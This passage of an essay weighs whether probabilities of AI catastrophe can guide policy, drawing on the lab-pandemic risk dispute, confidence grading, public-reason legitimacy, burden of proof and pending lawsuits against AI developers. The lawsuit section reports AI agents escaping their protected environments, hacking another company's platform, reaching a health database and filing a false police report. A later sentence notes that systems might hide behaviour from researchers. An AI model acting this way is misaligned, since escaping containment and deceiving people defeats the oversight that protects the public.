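US records from 2004 to 2010 contained four infections in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. Estimates of the chance of uncontrolled spread from epidemic models range from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons why this estimate could be too high or too low. Laboratories that do these experiments often take extra precautions, which would make the true risk lower. But the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, so the infection rate for high-containment laboratories alone must be higher than 0.2%.

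The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose group at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam had adapted bird flu to spread between ferrets, answered in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He kept the two steps and started from the same accident records, then made several adjustments for his own laboratory, where ten people had access to the virus.

| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by about | Basis |
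|---|---|---|
| None of the recorded infections involved a virus, and he counts by person instead of by laboratory | 14 | The same accident records |
| Staff use airtight cabinets, have extensive training and work in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Staff are vaccinated | 3 | Studies of flu vaccines |
| Staff take antiviral drugs after any possible exposure | 5 | Studies of the drugs |
| Vaccinated and treated people give off less virus | 100 | Assumption, with some support from studies |
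| Quarantine cuts an infected worker's contacts from about 100 to one or none | 100 | The laboratory's policy |
| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Assumption |

Together these adjustments divide the risk by about 40 million. The result is less than one escape in 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed nearly every row. They called the factor of ten for cabinets and training arbitrary. Many workers in the accident records already had vaccines and drugs, so dividing by the factors for vaccines and drugs counted the same protection twice. They thought vaccination and treatment would make an infected person five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. A record with no viral infections doesn't show that the rate is below one in 2,044. By the rule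 of three, the upper bound is three in 2,044, or about 0.15% per laboratory-year, which is close to their original 0.2%.

Their most important objection was that the safeguards can all fail together. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff moved dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they wrongly thought it was safe. A worker who caught a virus that way, in a building where nobody expected it, might not be vaccinated, given drugs or quarantined. If 1 in 100 infections happened like this, vaccines, drugs, reduced infectiousness and quarantine together couldn't reduce the risk by more than a factor of 100, whereas Fouchier's figures for them multiply to more than 140,000. This change alone would bring his estimate from one escape in 33 billion years to one in about 23 million years.

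In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"* (2015), Fouchier conceded that the factor of ten was an assumption that needed further analysis, that some of the viruses have no vaccine, and that safety measures can't stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out of the lab. He still considered the risk extremely low.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a later and much more detailed assessment by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, which put the annual chance that an accident in this research in the United States would start a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. With three or four American laboratories doing such work, Lipsitch and Inglesby's method would give about 0.03% to 0.4%, which overlaps with Gryphon's range. Fouchier's method would give a figure at least 100,000 times lower than the bottom of that range. No pandemic has tested Gryphon's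 estimate, so the overlap doesn't prove that Lipsitch and Inglesby were right, but the ends of Gryphon's carefully assessed range were only a factor of 50 apart.

Both sides of the dispute used the same kind of model and the same accident records, so the class of their estimates gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The inputs do give a reason, because most of the 40 million comes from assumptions about how well one laboratory's precautions would work, and from multiplying them as though they could never fail at the same time.

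### Six estimates compared

An estimate's structure and its numbers can have different sources, so classifying them separately is more useful. The table does this for six estimates and shows whether anyone can check the result. One, described by Beard and colleagues, is Martin Hellman's estimate of the chance that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis leads to nuclear war. He multiplied the probabilities of four events that would have to happen in sequence.

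| Estimate | Source of the structure | Source of the numbers | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver has an accident within a year: 5% | Treating the driver as typical of a group | Accident records | Yes, on thousands of drivers a year |
| An asteroid impact kills a quarter of humanity: 1 in 20,000 per century | Physical theory, plus assumptions about famine | Telescope surveys, plus judgment about how societies would cope | The impact rate, yes; the death toll, barely |
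| One laboratory's flu research starts a pandemic: 0.01% to 0.1% a year | Chain of two steps | Accident records and epidemic models | The infection rate, in part |
| A crisis like Cuba's leads to nuclear war | Chain of four events | Historical evidence that Hellman selected to avoid seeming alarmist | The early steps, from other crises |
| AI permanently disempowers nearly everyone by 2070: 5% (Carlsmith) | Chain of six premises | Judgment | The arrival of capable AI, but little after that |
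| AI causes human extinction by 2100: 3% (median AI expert in the 2022 tournament) | Each expert's own reasoning | Judgment | Only the same experts' forecasts of nearer events |

Four of the six estimates get their structure from a model, so a single label would group Carlsmith's estimate with the asteroid one. The columns for numbers and checking separate them. They also show why the laboratory estimate is a useful comparison for AI. There is no agreed list of pandemics that began in laboratories, but people record the accidents that could start one. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) refers to more than 50 documented accidental exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016. The AI incidents that companies disclose could support a similar estimate only if someone could model how a contained failure spreads, as epidemiologists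 can for an infection.

### Whether weak grounds add up

After rejecting frequencies and models, Narayanan and Kapoor write that "all that forecasters can do is to make up a number". Harford makes the same complaint sarcastically, asking why people don't "just make up a number and call it P(doom)". That conclusion doesn't follow from showing that neither frequencies nor models are enough alone. Accident records can't give the probability of a laboratory pandemic without a model of how infections spread, and the model is no use without an infection rate. Rejecting each because it is insufficient alone would leave the laboratory estimate with no support, although together they support it fairly well.

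Several weak grounds for the same quantity can also reinforce one another. Imagine three methods of estimating a risk, each typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If their errors are independent, the geometric mean of the three estimates will typically be wrong by a factor of:

10^(1/√3) ≈ 3.8

That is a real improvement, but reducing the typical error to a factor of two would take 11 independent methods. If the correlation between any two methods' errors is 0.5, the typical error with three methods is a factor of 6.6, and adding more methods cannot bring it below a factor of about five.

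Methods of estimating AI risk probably share errors. A forecaster might cite the extinction of less capable species, the number of possible goals that would lead an AI to seek power, and the opinions of worried experts. But all three assume that advanced AI will pursue goals of its own, and many of the experts are worried because of the other two arguments. If that assumption is wrong, all three will be wrong in the same direction. The forecaster also chooses which methods to include, so someone who already expects a catastrophe can easily find several that support that view.

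Good grounds for one step don't make up for poor grounds for another. If a forecaster multiplies three probabilities each known to within 10% and a fourth that could be wrong by a factor of 40, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 40. Most of the measurable evidence on AI concerns when powerful systems will arrive and how often present ones misbehave. It can't compensate for the lack of evidence about whether people would lose control permanently. Weak grounds can in principle combine into stronger ones, but those available for AI mostly bear on different steps or share the same assumptions.

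### Graded alternatives

If support comes in degrees, one alternative to sorting estimates into classes is to grade them. Friedman and Zeckhauser separate a probability from the confidence it deserves, and divide confidence into three parts:

- *Reliability of available evidence* is the extent to which a judgment reflects knowledge of the case instead of prior beliefs.
- *Range of reasonable opinion* is how far apart the plausible estimates are.
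- *Responsiveness to new information* is how much further study might change the estimate.

Probability and confidence can differ sharply. In 2007 CIA director Michael Hayden told President George W. Bush that a building at al-Kibar in Syria was surely part of a nuclear weapons programme. But he could express only "low confidence" in this judgement, because analysts had not found the other facilities such a programme would need. Bush decided not to attack the building.

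Narayanan and Kapoor recommend Friedman and Zeckhauser's work in their reading list and write that AI forecasts do poorly on evidence and range, so they already use a graded scheme alongside their three classes. They don't rate the forecasts on responsiveness, which bears on whether to wait for more research. If a year of research could plausibly move an estimate from 10% to either 1% or 40%, there is a strong reason to do it, even if the grounds for the 10% are weak.

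Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest a way to measure how reliable the evidence is. An analyst compares her present judgment with the one she would have reached if she had started by giving every relevant hypothesis equal credibility. A small difference means her prior matters little. By this measure, an estimate of house fires based on 10,000 houses is very reliable, and an estimate of AI catastrophe is not. But the measure relies on the principle of indifference, so its result depends on which hypotheses the analyst lists.

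Friedman and Zeckhauser's scheme also differs from the threefold one on which estimates have the best support. A doctor might tell a patient that she almost certainly doesn't have a certain disease, simply because it is rare. Friedman and Zeckhauser call this high certainty without reliable evidence, since the doctor has run no tests on her. Narayanan and Kapoor would call it a well-grounded inductive estimate, like an insurer's when pricing a new driver. If the disease's rate comes from millions of patients, the doctor will seldom be wrong across many patients, but he knows almost nothing particular to this one. A minister choosing between the two schemes has to decide whether she wants support from a reliable rate across many cases or from evidence about the case at hand.

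People seem able to use the three parts. In one of Friedman and Zeckhauser's survey experiments, each part separately influenced how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions. In another, people without national security training could consistently tell the parts apart when making political forecasts. These results show that the distinctions are clear enough to use, but not that people's ratings are accurate.

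The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rates the strength of knowledge behind a finding more simply. Beard and colleagues, who consider its approach a good example, say the panel uses words such as "likely" for probability and reports confidence separately, on one scale that combines the evidence with the level of agreement. A single scale is easy to read but can hide important differences. A finding that experts agree on despite thin evidence could get the same rating as one they dispute despite plentiful evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser similarly criticise American intelligence guidelines for defining confidence partly by the number of sources, although one decisive source can be enough.

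Reporting confidence separately may also avoid some of the confusion that ranges cause. In 2011, estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan ran from 30% or 40% up to 95%, and President Obama said he found the discussion confusing. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that analysts can always condense such a range into one clearer number. Walley and others who defend imprecise probability would disagree, but either side could add a rating of the evidence to its estimates.

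### The form that survives

Grading lets a forecaster attach "low confidence" to any number without explaining where it came from. The sharp, threefold classification avoids this, because someone who announces 10% has to point to past cases or a model, or else admit that it is a personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor want such explanations published with every forecast. They praise the 2022 tournament for its transparency and say policymakers should ignore surveys of researchers that report only the combined numbers.

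The gain-of-function dispute supports them on this. Both sides published their inputs, so each could say exactly which ones it rejected, and Fouchier conceded several points within three months. Readers can find plain mistakes as well. Lipsitch and Inglesby supposed that an escaped virus would infect 24% to 38% of seven billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. They gave the lowest death toll as 2 million, but their own inputs imply about 17 million:

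7 billion × 0.24 × 0.01 ≈ 17 million

Their figure for expected deaths fits a toll of about 20 million, so the 2 million is probably a misprint. *Gain-of-Function Research*, a work on the ethics of these experiments, repeats the 2 million in a quotation from another author. Nobody could catch an error like that in a survey median, because there is no calculation to check it against.

This is a good reason to ask what a number is based on, but it is better to ask about each input than about the whole estimate. The forecaster should say whether an input comes from a frequency, a model or a judgment, whether the person who made the judgment has a record on similar questions, and how much the total would change if the input were wrong. In the laboratory estimate, the infection rate comes from records, and the chance of spread comes from models that disagree enough to change the total twelvefold.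 In Carlsmith's estimate, nearly every input is a judgment, and nobody has a record of judging whether an AI failure would become permanent.

Used this way, the classification still counts against precise estimates of AI catastrophe. Some of the inputs to these estimates have a little inductive and deductive support, so Narayanan and Kapoor can no longer say the estimates have none. But they can say that the steps where forecasters disagree most lack this support, so it gives a sceptic little reason to prefer 10% to 1%.

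## Personal probabilities in private and in public decisions

Someone making a decision about her own life can act on her own probability of AI catastrophe, even if she can't defend it to a sceptic. Savage's theory of choice requires only that her preferences be consistent. If they are, she chooses as though she had assigned a probability to every event and a value to every outcome, and picked the action with the highest expected value. An engineer who thinks catastrophe 10% likely might leave her job at an AI company while a colleague who thinks it 0.1% likely stays, and neither has made a mistake by Savage's standard if her preferences are consistent.

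A government acts for millions of citizens whose beliefs and values differ, and Savage's theory doesn't specify whose probabilities it should use. Averaging the citizens' probabilities, though it seems fair, can lead to a policy that none of them wants. Suppose a safeguard would certainly prevent an AI failure and would cost each of two taxpayers £50. Ann thinks the failure is 40% likely but would lose only £100 from it. Ben thinks it is 2% likely but would lose £2,000. Each therefore expects to lose £40 without the safeguard, so neither wants to pay £50 for it. But a government that used their average probability, 21%, would expect them to lose £441 in total and would buy the safeguard for £100.

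Ann's expected saving: 0.4 × £100 = £40

Ben's expected saving: 0.02 × £2,000 = £40

Average probability times average loss: 0.21 × £1,050 ≈ £220

Neither of them would pay £50, yet a government that averaged their probabilities and their losses would buy the safeguard. In 1979 the economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved that, under fairly general conditions, no method of pooling beliefs and values separately can rule out such results unless the government adopts one person's beliefs. The government could instead follow the taxpayers' shared verdict, but at least one of them must be wrong about the odds. If Ben accepted Ann's 40%, the safeguard would save him £800. So a government needs a political reason for relying on one set of probabilities, such as the authority of an elected minister or a committee that parliament appointed.

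Narayanan and Kapoor count companies among the private decision makers whom forecasts may help. But if the engineer misjudges the risk in deciding whether to change jobs, she bears most of the consequences herself, whereas if an AI company trains a dangerous model because it wrongly thinks the risk is small, nearly all of the harm falls on people who had no say. A personal probability is therefore not a good enough basis for a decision that could kill outsiders, even when a private company makes it.

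### The legitimacy argument

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using these probabilities in government has three premises:

1. A government must justify coercion to the people it binds.
2. The justification may not rest on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
3. Personal probabilities of AI catastrophe are such beliefs.

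If all three are true, a government must not restrict AI development because of such probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor call the rule against acting on beliefs that reasonable people can reject a core principle of liberal democracy, and repeat it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The rule closely resembles the philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason, which concerns how a government can legitimately bind citizens who disagree deeply about religion and morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* states the general principle that a coercive law is justified if and only if every member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it. "Every member" here means people as they would be with adequate information and sound reasoning, so nobody can veto a law through stubbornness or faulty reasoning.

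Rawls applied his requirement more narrowly than Narayanan and Kapoor apply theirs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, he limited it to constitutional essentials, such as voting rights and basic liberties, and matters of basic justice, such as the distribution of wealth. Legislators could settle other questions on grounds that not everyone shared. A ban on publishing AI models might restrict free speech and so fall under his requirement, but requiring a licence to train very large models looks more like ordinary business regulation.

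Some critics doubt that anyone can draw this line, since almost every law affects somebody's rights or resources. The philosopher Charles Larmore extends the requirement to all coercion, and Narayanan and Kapoor need something like his version. But a requirement that wide may make it hard for governments to pursue many goals that most people consider legitimate. It would also apply to the public funding for defences against AI that Narayanan and Kapoor propose. They say this funding, unlike licences, doesn't restrict freedom, but it comes from taxes, and people who refuse to pay taxes face penalties.

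### Disputed evidence and disputed values

The second premise is easiest to accept for religious beliefs, but Rawls did not sharply separate these from claims about what will happen, such as a probability of catastrophe. He gave several reasons why sensible people disagree, which he called the burdens of judgment, and one is that scientific evidence is often complex and conflicting. He also wanted citizens to rely on "plain truths now widely accepted" and uncontroversial science, and to leave out elaborate economic theories that are in dispute. By that rule, a disputed 10% probability of catastrophe is as unsuitable a basis for government decisions as a disputed religious doctrine.

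The rule is hard to apply, however. *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason* objects that Rawls never explains when science counts as uncontroversial, or why a government should set aside controversial beliefs. If a few dissenting experts were enough to make a finding controversial, a company could block a health regulation by paying some scientists to dispute the finding behind it.

Rawls could be strict about evidence because he applied the rule to few questions. A central bank sets interest rates using disputed theories of inflation, and he could treat that as ordinary policy. Narayanan and Kapoor are as strict but apply the rule much more widely, which would rule out a good deal of normal government. They do soften the requirement for policies with lower stakes, such as preparing for economic disruption, where they write that it is less important for forecasts to satisfy every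 reasonable person. This makes their position more plausible, but it turns a prohibition into a matter of degree. A government must then weigh how much justification a policy needs, and people who fear extinction will say that it should also consider the stakes of inaction.

A weaker standard may suit scientific evidence better. *Public Justification* calls a reason accessible if everyone can see, by standards they all share, that it is justified for the person who offers it, even if they don't accept it themselves. *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism’s Accessibility Requirement* uses scientific reasons to defend this standard against stricter ones that would exclude too much. A record of AI systems escaping their test environments would probably pass, since both sides accept such records as evidence, though they disagree about how much they prove. Hubinger's "more than 10%" would fail if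 offered without reasons, because nobody could judge by any shared standard whether he was justified in choosing it. If he published his reasons, some of them might pass even if the number did not.

Even uncontroversial evidence would not be enough to justify a coercive policy. Bellolio (2019), in *Quine, Science, and Political Liberalism*, argues that such policies need political values as well as sound rules of inquiry. Two citizens might agree that the chance of catastrophe is 1% and disagree about whether to accept it in return for faster medical research. Better forecasting would not settle their disagreement, because it is about values.

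The third premise is clearly true of precise figures, since reasonable people can reject both the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates from the 2022 tournament. But they can also reject the claim that the risk is negligible, so the premise does not justify leaving AI alone.

Some theorists of public justification also avoid the third premise by allowing citizens to endorse the same law for different reasons. One citizen might support mandatory reporting of AI incidents because she fears extinction, and another because he fears fraud. On this "convergence" view, the government needs each citizen to have a sufficient reason for the law, but they don't have to agree about p(doom). The view would not justify a ban on AI development as long as some reasonable citizens see no sufficient reason for one.

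### Risks imposed without consent

People who want restrictions can also use the legitimacy argument. They can say that a government exposes people to a risk they never accepted if it lets companies build a technology that might kill everyone. A reasonable citizen who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% could reject a ban, while one who puts it at 20% could reject the absence of a ban. If both policies needed a justification that no reasonable person could reject, both would fail. The law would then have to fall back on a default, which would determine whether companies could build the technology.

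Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that a government that permits AI training forces nobody to do anything, and that the principle of public justification covers only what governments force people to do. The difference is real but matters less than it seems, because liberals have always allowed governments to stop people from harming others. The police can stop a drunk driver before he hits anyone, and they have good evidence from thousands of crashes that drunk driving is dangerous. The dispute over AI is largely about whether comparable evidence exists, so the reply leads back to the question of what grounds people have for their probabilities.

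Theories of public justification also tend to leave out most of the people at risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theorists usually identify the public with the members of one country and leave out future generations. Most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States, but about 96% of people live elsewhere. They can't vote on American AI rules, although an AI catastrophe would affect them just as much. Extinction would also prevent any later generations from existing. Readers will find the legitimacy argument incomplete if they think those generations have a claim on us, but not if they think governments answer only to living citizens.

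### Who bears the burden of proof

The default of permission rests on a presumption in favour of liberty, which many liberal philosophers share. Stanley Benn wrote that the burden of justification "falls on the interferer, not on the person interfered with". Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to AI, arguing that because high estimates of the risk are used to argue for restricting freedom, the people who cite those estimates must justify them and answer concerns that they are too high.

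They go further in a footnote, where they treat reasons that forecasters might *underestimate* the risk as outside their scope. The presumption in favour of liberty doesn't justify leaving those reasons out. A criminal court puts the burden of proof on the prosecution, but it hears evidence from both sides. If a judge let lawyers challenge witnesses only for exaggerating the defendant's guilt, the jury would get a distorted picture. Similarly, a minister who corrects an estimate only for upward errors will usually end up with one that is too low. She can get the best available estimate first and then decide how much proof to require.

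Price puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the risk. His title, *Big Bang, Low Bar*, refers to the principle that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and concentrate on present risks. Price thought the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the danger with the certainty that such high stakes demand.

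His main example is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals for the booster rockets. Six months before the launch, he warned his managers that the seals could fail catastrophically. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous to fly. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay. One NASA official said he was appalled, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The managers then overruled their engineers, and seven people died.

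Price also draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares hospitals with courts. An emergency room admits many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be worse, while a court lets some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person would be worse. Which side should bear the burden of proof therefore depends on which error would be worse. For a technology that threatens the species, Price suggests the accident rate of commercial flights, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. With eight billion people alive, even that limit allows 800 expected deaths.

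The comparison with *Challenger* has a weakness that Price doesn't discuss. Boisjoly's remedy was to wait for a warmer day, which would have been a minor setback for NASA and removed most of the danger he was worried about. Nobody knows how long a pause in AI development would have to last, or what would make it safe to resume. Choosing a disaster as the example also leaves out warnings that proved false. If engineers often oppose launches that would have gone well, always heeding them could mean giving up a great deal, though it might still be worth it.

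Price answers the worry that his principle would forbid almost anything. In what philosophers call Pascal's mugging, someone invents a catastrophe so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to require drastic action. Price accepts the point in general but replies that it isn't relevant to AI, since the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". This reply relies on the same personal probabilities that Narayanan and Kapoor reject, so it will not persuade them. He also replies, more effectively, that when a choice is unavoidable, doing nothing is one of the options and needs a reason like any other.

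The two burdens conflict less than they appear to, because they apply to different actions. Price sets a low bar for taking a risk seriously and investigating it, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor set a high one for restricting what people may do. Cost-benefit analysis can accommodate both. A policy is worth its cost, on average, if the probability of catastrophe is above:

cost of the policy / (share of the risk it removes × loss from the catastrophe)

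For example, if each of eight billion lives is valued at £1 million, the total loss would be £8,000 trillion. A £1 billion research programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe were above 1 in 800,000. A pause in AI development that removed the same share of the risk but cost the world £10 trillion would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 1.25%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% would justify the research but not the pause, while the experts' 3% would justify both.

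This calculation assigns no value to lost freedom, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it is unclear how anyone could. If counting future generations made the loss 1,000 times larger, any probability above about 1 in 80,000 would justify the pause. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this kind of reasoning could make preventing extinction everyone's top priority at all times. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that the pause reduces the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restrictions would probably increase it. If they are right, no probability of catastrophe would justify the pause, and a higher p(doom) would be a reason to oppose it more strongly. So a government needs grounds for its estimate of a policy's effect at least as much as for its estimate of the danger.

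### Rules for expert judgment

Public bodies already use expert judgment where data are missing, and some have rules to make it accountable. The best-known rules come from Roger Cooke, the mathematician whose method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The table compares estimates of AI catastrophe against these rules.

| Cooke's rule | What it requires | Could estimates of AI catastrophe meet it? |
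|---|---|---|
| Open to scrutiny | Reviewers can examine the experts' answers and reproduce the result | Yes. The 2022 tournament published detailed reasons |
| Tested | Analysts check experts against questions with known answers | For AI progress and incidents, but not for permanent loss of control |
| Neutral | The method encourages experts to say what they really believe | With difficulty, since nobody can reward accuracy about extinction |
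| Fair | Analysts do not prejudge any expert before the tests | Yes, if they recruit both worried and unworried experts |

To apply the second rule, analysts ask each expert for a range that she is 90% sure contains the answer to each test question. If only six of her ten ranges contain the answer, she gets very little weight, because a well-calibrated expert would do this badly only about 1% of the time. Analysts often publish the experts' names without linking them to particular answers, so that the experts can speak freely, but keep the full record for reviewers.

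The European Food Safety Authority's 2014 guidance describes three ways of eliciting experts' judgments, including Cooke's method and the Delphi technique, and divides responsibility for defining the question, choosing the experts and running the sessions. The US Environmental Protection Agency commissioned a study in 2006 that asked 12 experts how strongly fine particles in the air affect death rates, and used their answers alongside estimates from epidemiology to analyse the benefits of new air-quality standards. Large studies of real populations had already measured in part the quantity these experts were judging, whereas experts on AI catastrophe would have to judge something that nobody has measured.

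An elicitation under these rules could still improve on what governments have now if it tested the experts on the steps that have checkable analogues and reported the other steps as untested. Neither Hubinger's figure nor Amodei's comes from such a procedure. But an official process might also give untested numbers unwarranted authority, because readers tend to remember the final figure and forget which inputs passed a test.

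Experts find it hard to be neutral because they have values too. Douglas argues that scientists, like everyone else, should consider the consequences of their errors. An expert who does this might raise her estimate to make ministers act, and a minister who suspects this might lower it again. Badano argues in *Public Reason, Values in Science, and the Shifting Boundaries* that scientific advisers to policymakers have the same moral duty as officials to follow public reason. An expert could respect both ideas by reporting the probability she believes and explaining separately which errors would be most dangerous. Elected officials can then decide how much risk to accept, and voters can hold them responsible for that decision.

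### The companies' own warnings in court

Personal probabilities are already entering public decisions without any such procedure. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. The nonprofits allege that the companies' conduct breaks California's law on unfair business practices and creates a public nuisance.

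The first pages of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) rely heavily on statements by company leaders. They quote Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", Musk's warning of "civilization destruction", and a remark by Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that AI will probably lead to the end of the world. They also cite Anthropic's statement in a stock-market filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, which concerns the size of the loss, not its probability.

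Amodei's 25% has all the weaknesses of other personal probabilities as evidence of how dangerous AI is. It is his chance that things go "really, really badly", which doesn't specify an event or an end date. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, notes that he also gave a three in four chance that things go well. But the figure is good evidence of what he believes, even without a reference class to support it. Such beliefs can matter morally and legally even if they are guesses. Someone who fires a gun into a shed he thinks has a one in four chance of being occupied is reckless, however he arrived at that figure.

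The companies' warnings also partly answer the complaint that restrictions are illegitimate because they rest on other people's controversial beliefs. A court that restricted Anthropic would be acting on a danger that its own chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes seriously. But the order would also bind companies whose leaders think the danger is small, and would affect everyone who wants to use the new models. Amodei's estimate of 25% also doesn't imply that he should accept a halt, because he could consistently think the risk would be higher if the more careful companies stopped while others carried on.

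The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs therefore need more than quotations. They say that scientists and independent experts support the companies' fears, and they also describe incidents. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their protected environments and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI took days to notice. Other agents gained access to an Australian health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. From these events, a court has something much closer to a frequency, though for far smaller harms. They might justify an order to improve containment without any estimate of extinction risk. Stopping all frontier development would be much harder to justify from the incidents alone, because the case for it depends on what more capable systems would do.

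Other plaintiffs have asked for conditions instead of a halt. Claims Journal reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want to stop it from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. A judge could impose either condition without choosing a p(doom). For the states' condition, though, someone would still have to decide how confident the company must be that its models are aligned, and requiring 99.9% confidence is very different from requiring 90%.

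### Policies that need no agreed number

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they doubt compromise between the two camps would work, because some measures that would help against one danger make another worse. Restricting advanced AI to a few companies might make a superintelligence easier to contain, but it would also concentrate power, and fewer outside researchers could study the most capable systems. If many products relied on the same model, a single flaw could expose them all.

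They recommend resilience instead, which means preparing to limit harm when it comes, whatever its source. Their proposals fall into four groups, and they describe the first three as "no regret" policies:

- *Strengthening society in general*, for example by protecting the free press and fair labour markets.
- *Building the capacity to respond*, through research on AI risks, technical expertise in government and transparency requirements for developers.
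- *Defending against specific dangers*, with early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.
- *Spreading AI and its oversight more widely*, by encouraging competition and open models and by having several regulators instead of one.

A later essay by Kapoor and Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives examples. After computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage, companies improved their software and paid people to report flaws, and neither companies nor governments restricted access to the internet. Governments could guard against biological attacks by requiring better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience has attracted little investment. It requires many agencies to cooperate, while a president can restrict a few companies by executive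 order.

The essay also sets a higher bar for "extraordinary" interventions, which act on harms that haven't happened yet, restrict people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypass normal democratic processes. The criterion about responsibility fits misuse, since a company that builds a general tool isn't directly responsible when a terrorist abuses it. It fits loss of control poorly, because a company is directly responsible if its own system escapes. Most of the essay's examples of resilience also concern misuse. Better software and DNA screening might slow down a hostile superintelligence, but people who fear one expect it to look for gaps in the defences.

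Research is another policy that both sides can support. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further study could show whether it is. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further observations resolved the question. But AI research might increase the danger it studies, which observing an asteroid doesn't do. Astronomers also had seven years, while AI researchers may have to study systems that are changing quickly, some of which could learn to hide the behaviour in question.

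These proposals don't require everyone to accept the same probability. Supporters can have different reasons for incident reporting, as the convergence view allows. That doesn't mean governments can choose the proposals without any view of the risk. A reader who commented on the 2024 essay accepted that policies should help if the risk is negligible, and asked whether they shouldn't also help if it is high. Early warning systems and DNA screening would probably help in both cases, but a government that stopped there would have good reason for regret if the chance of catastrophe were 30% and a stricter policy would have reduced it. These measures are "no regret" compared with doing nothing. How much to spend on them also depends on the size of the danger, since the same money could pay for hospitals.

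The assumption is clearest in the fourth group. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open models and wider access might make a superintelligence harder to control, but they recommend going ahead cautiously for now, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. Suppose that releasing a powerful model openly would bring a benefit of 1 if AI remains a normal technology, and a loss of 50 if it leads to an uncontrollable superintelligence. The release is worthwhile, on average, only if the chance of an uncontrollable superintelligence is below 1 in 51, or about 2%. Someone who puts that chance at 10% would refuse to release the model. Being ready to change course helps if the warning signs come early enough, but nobody can withdraw an open model once people have copied it.
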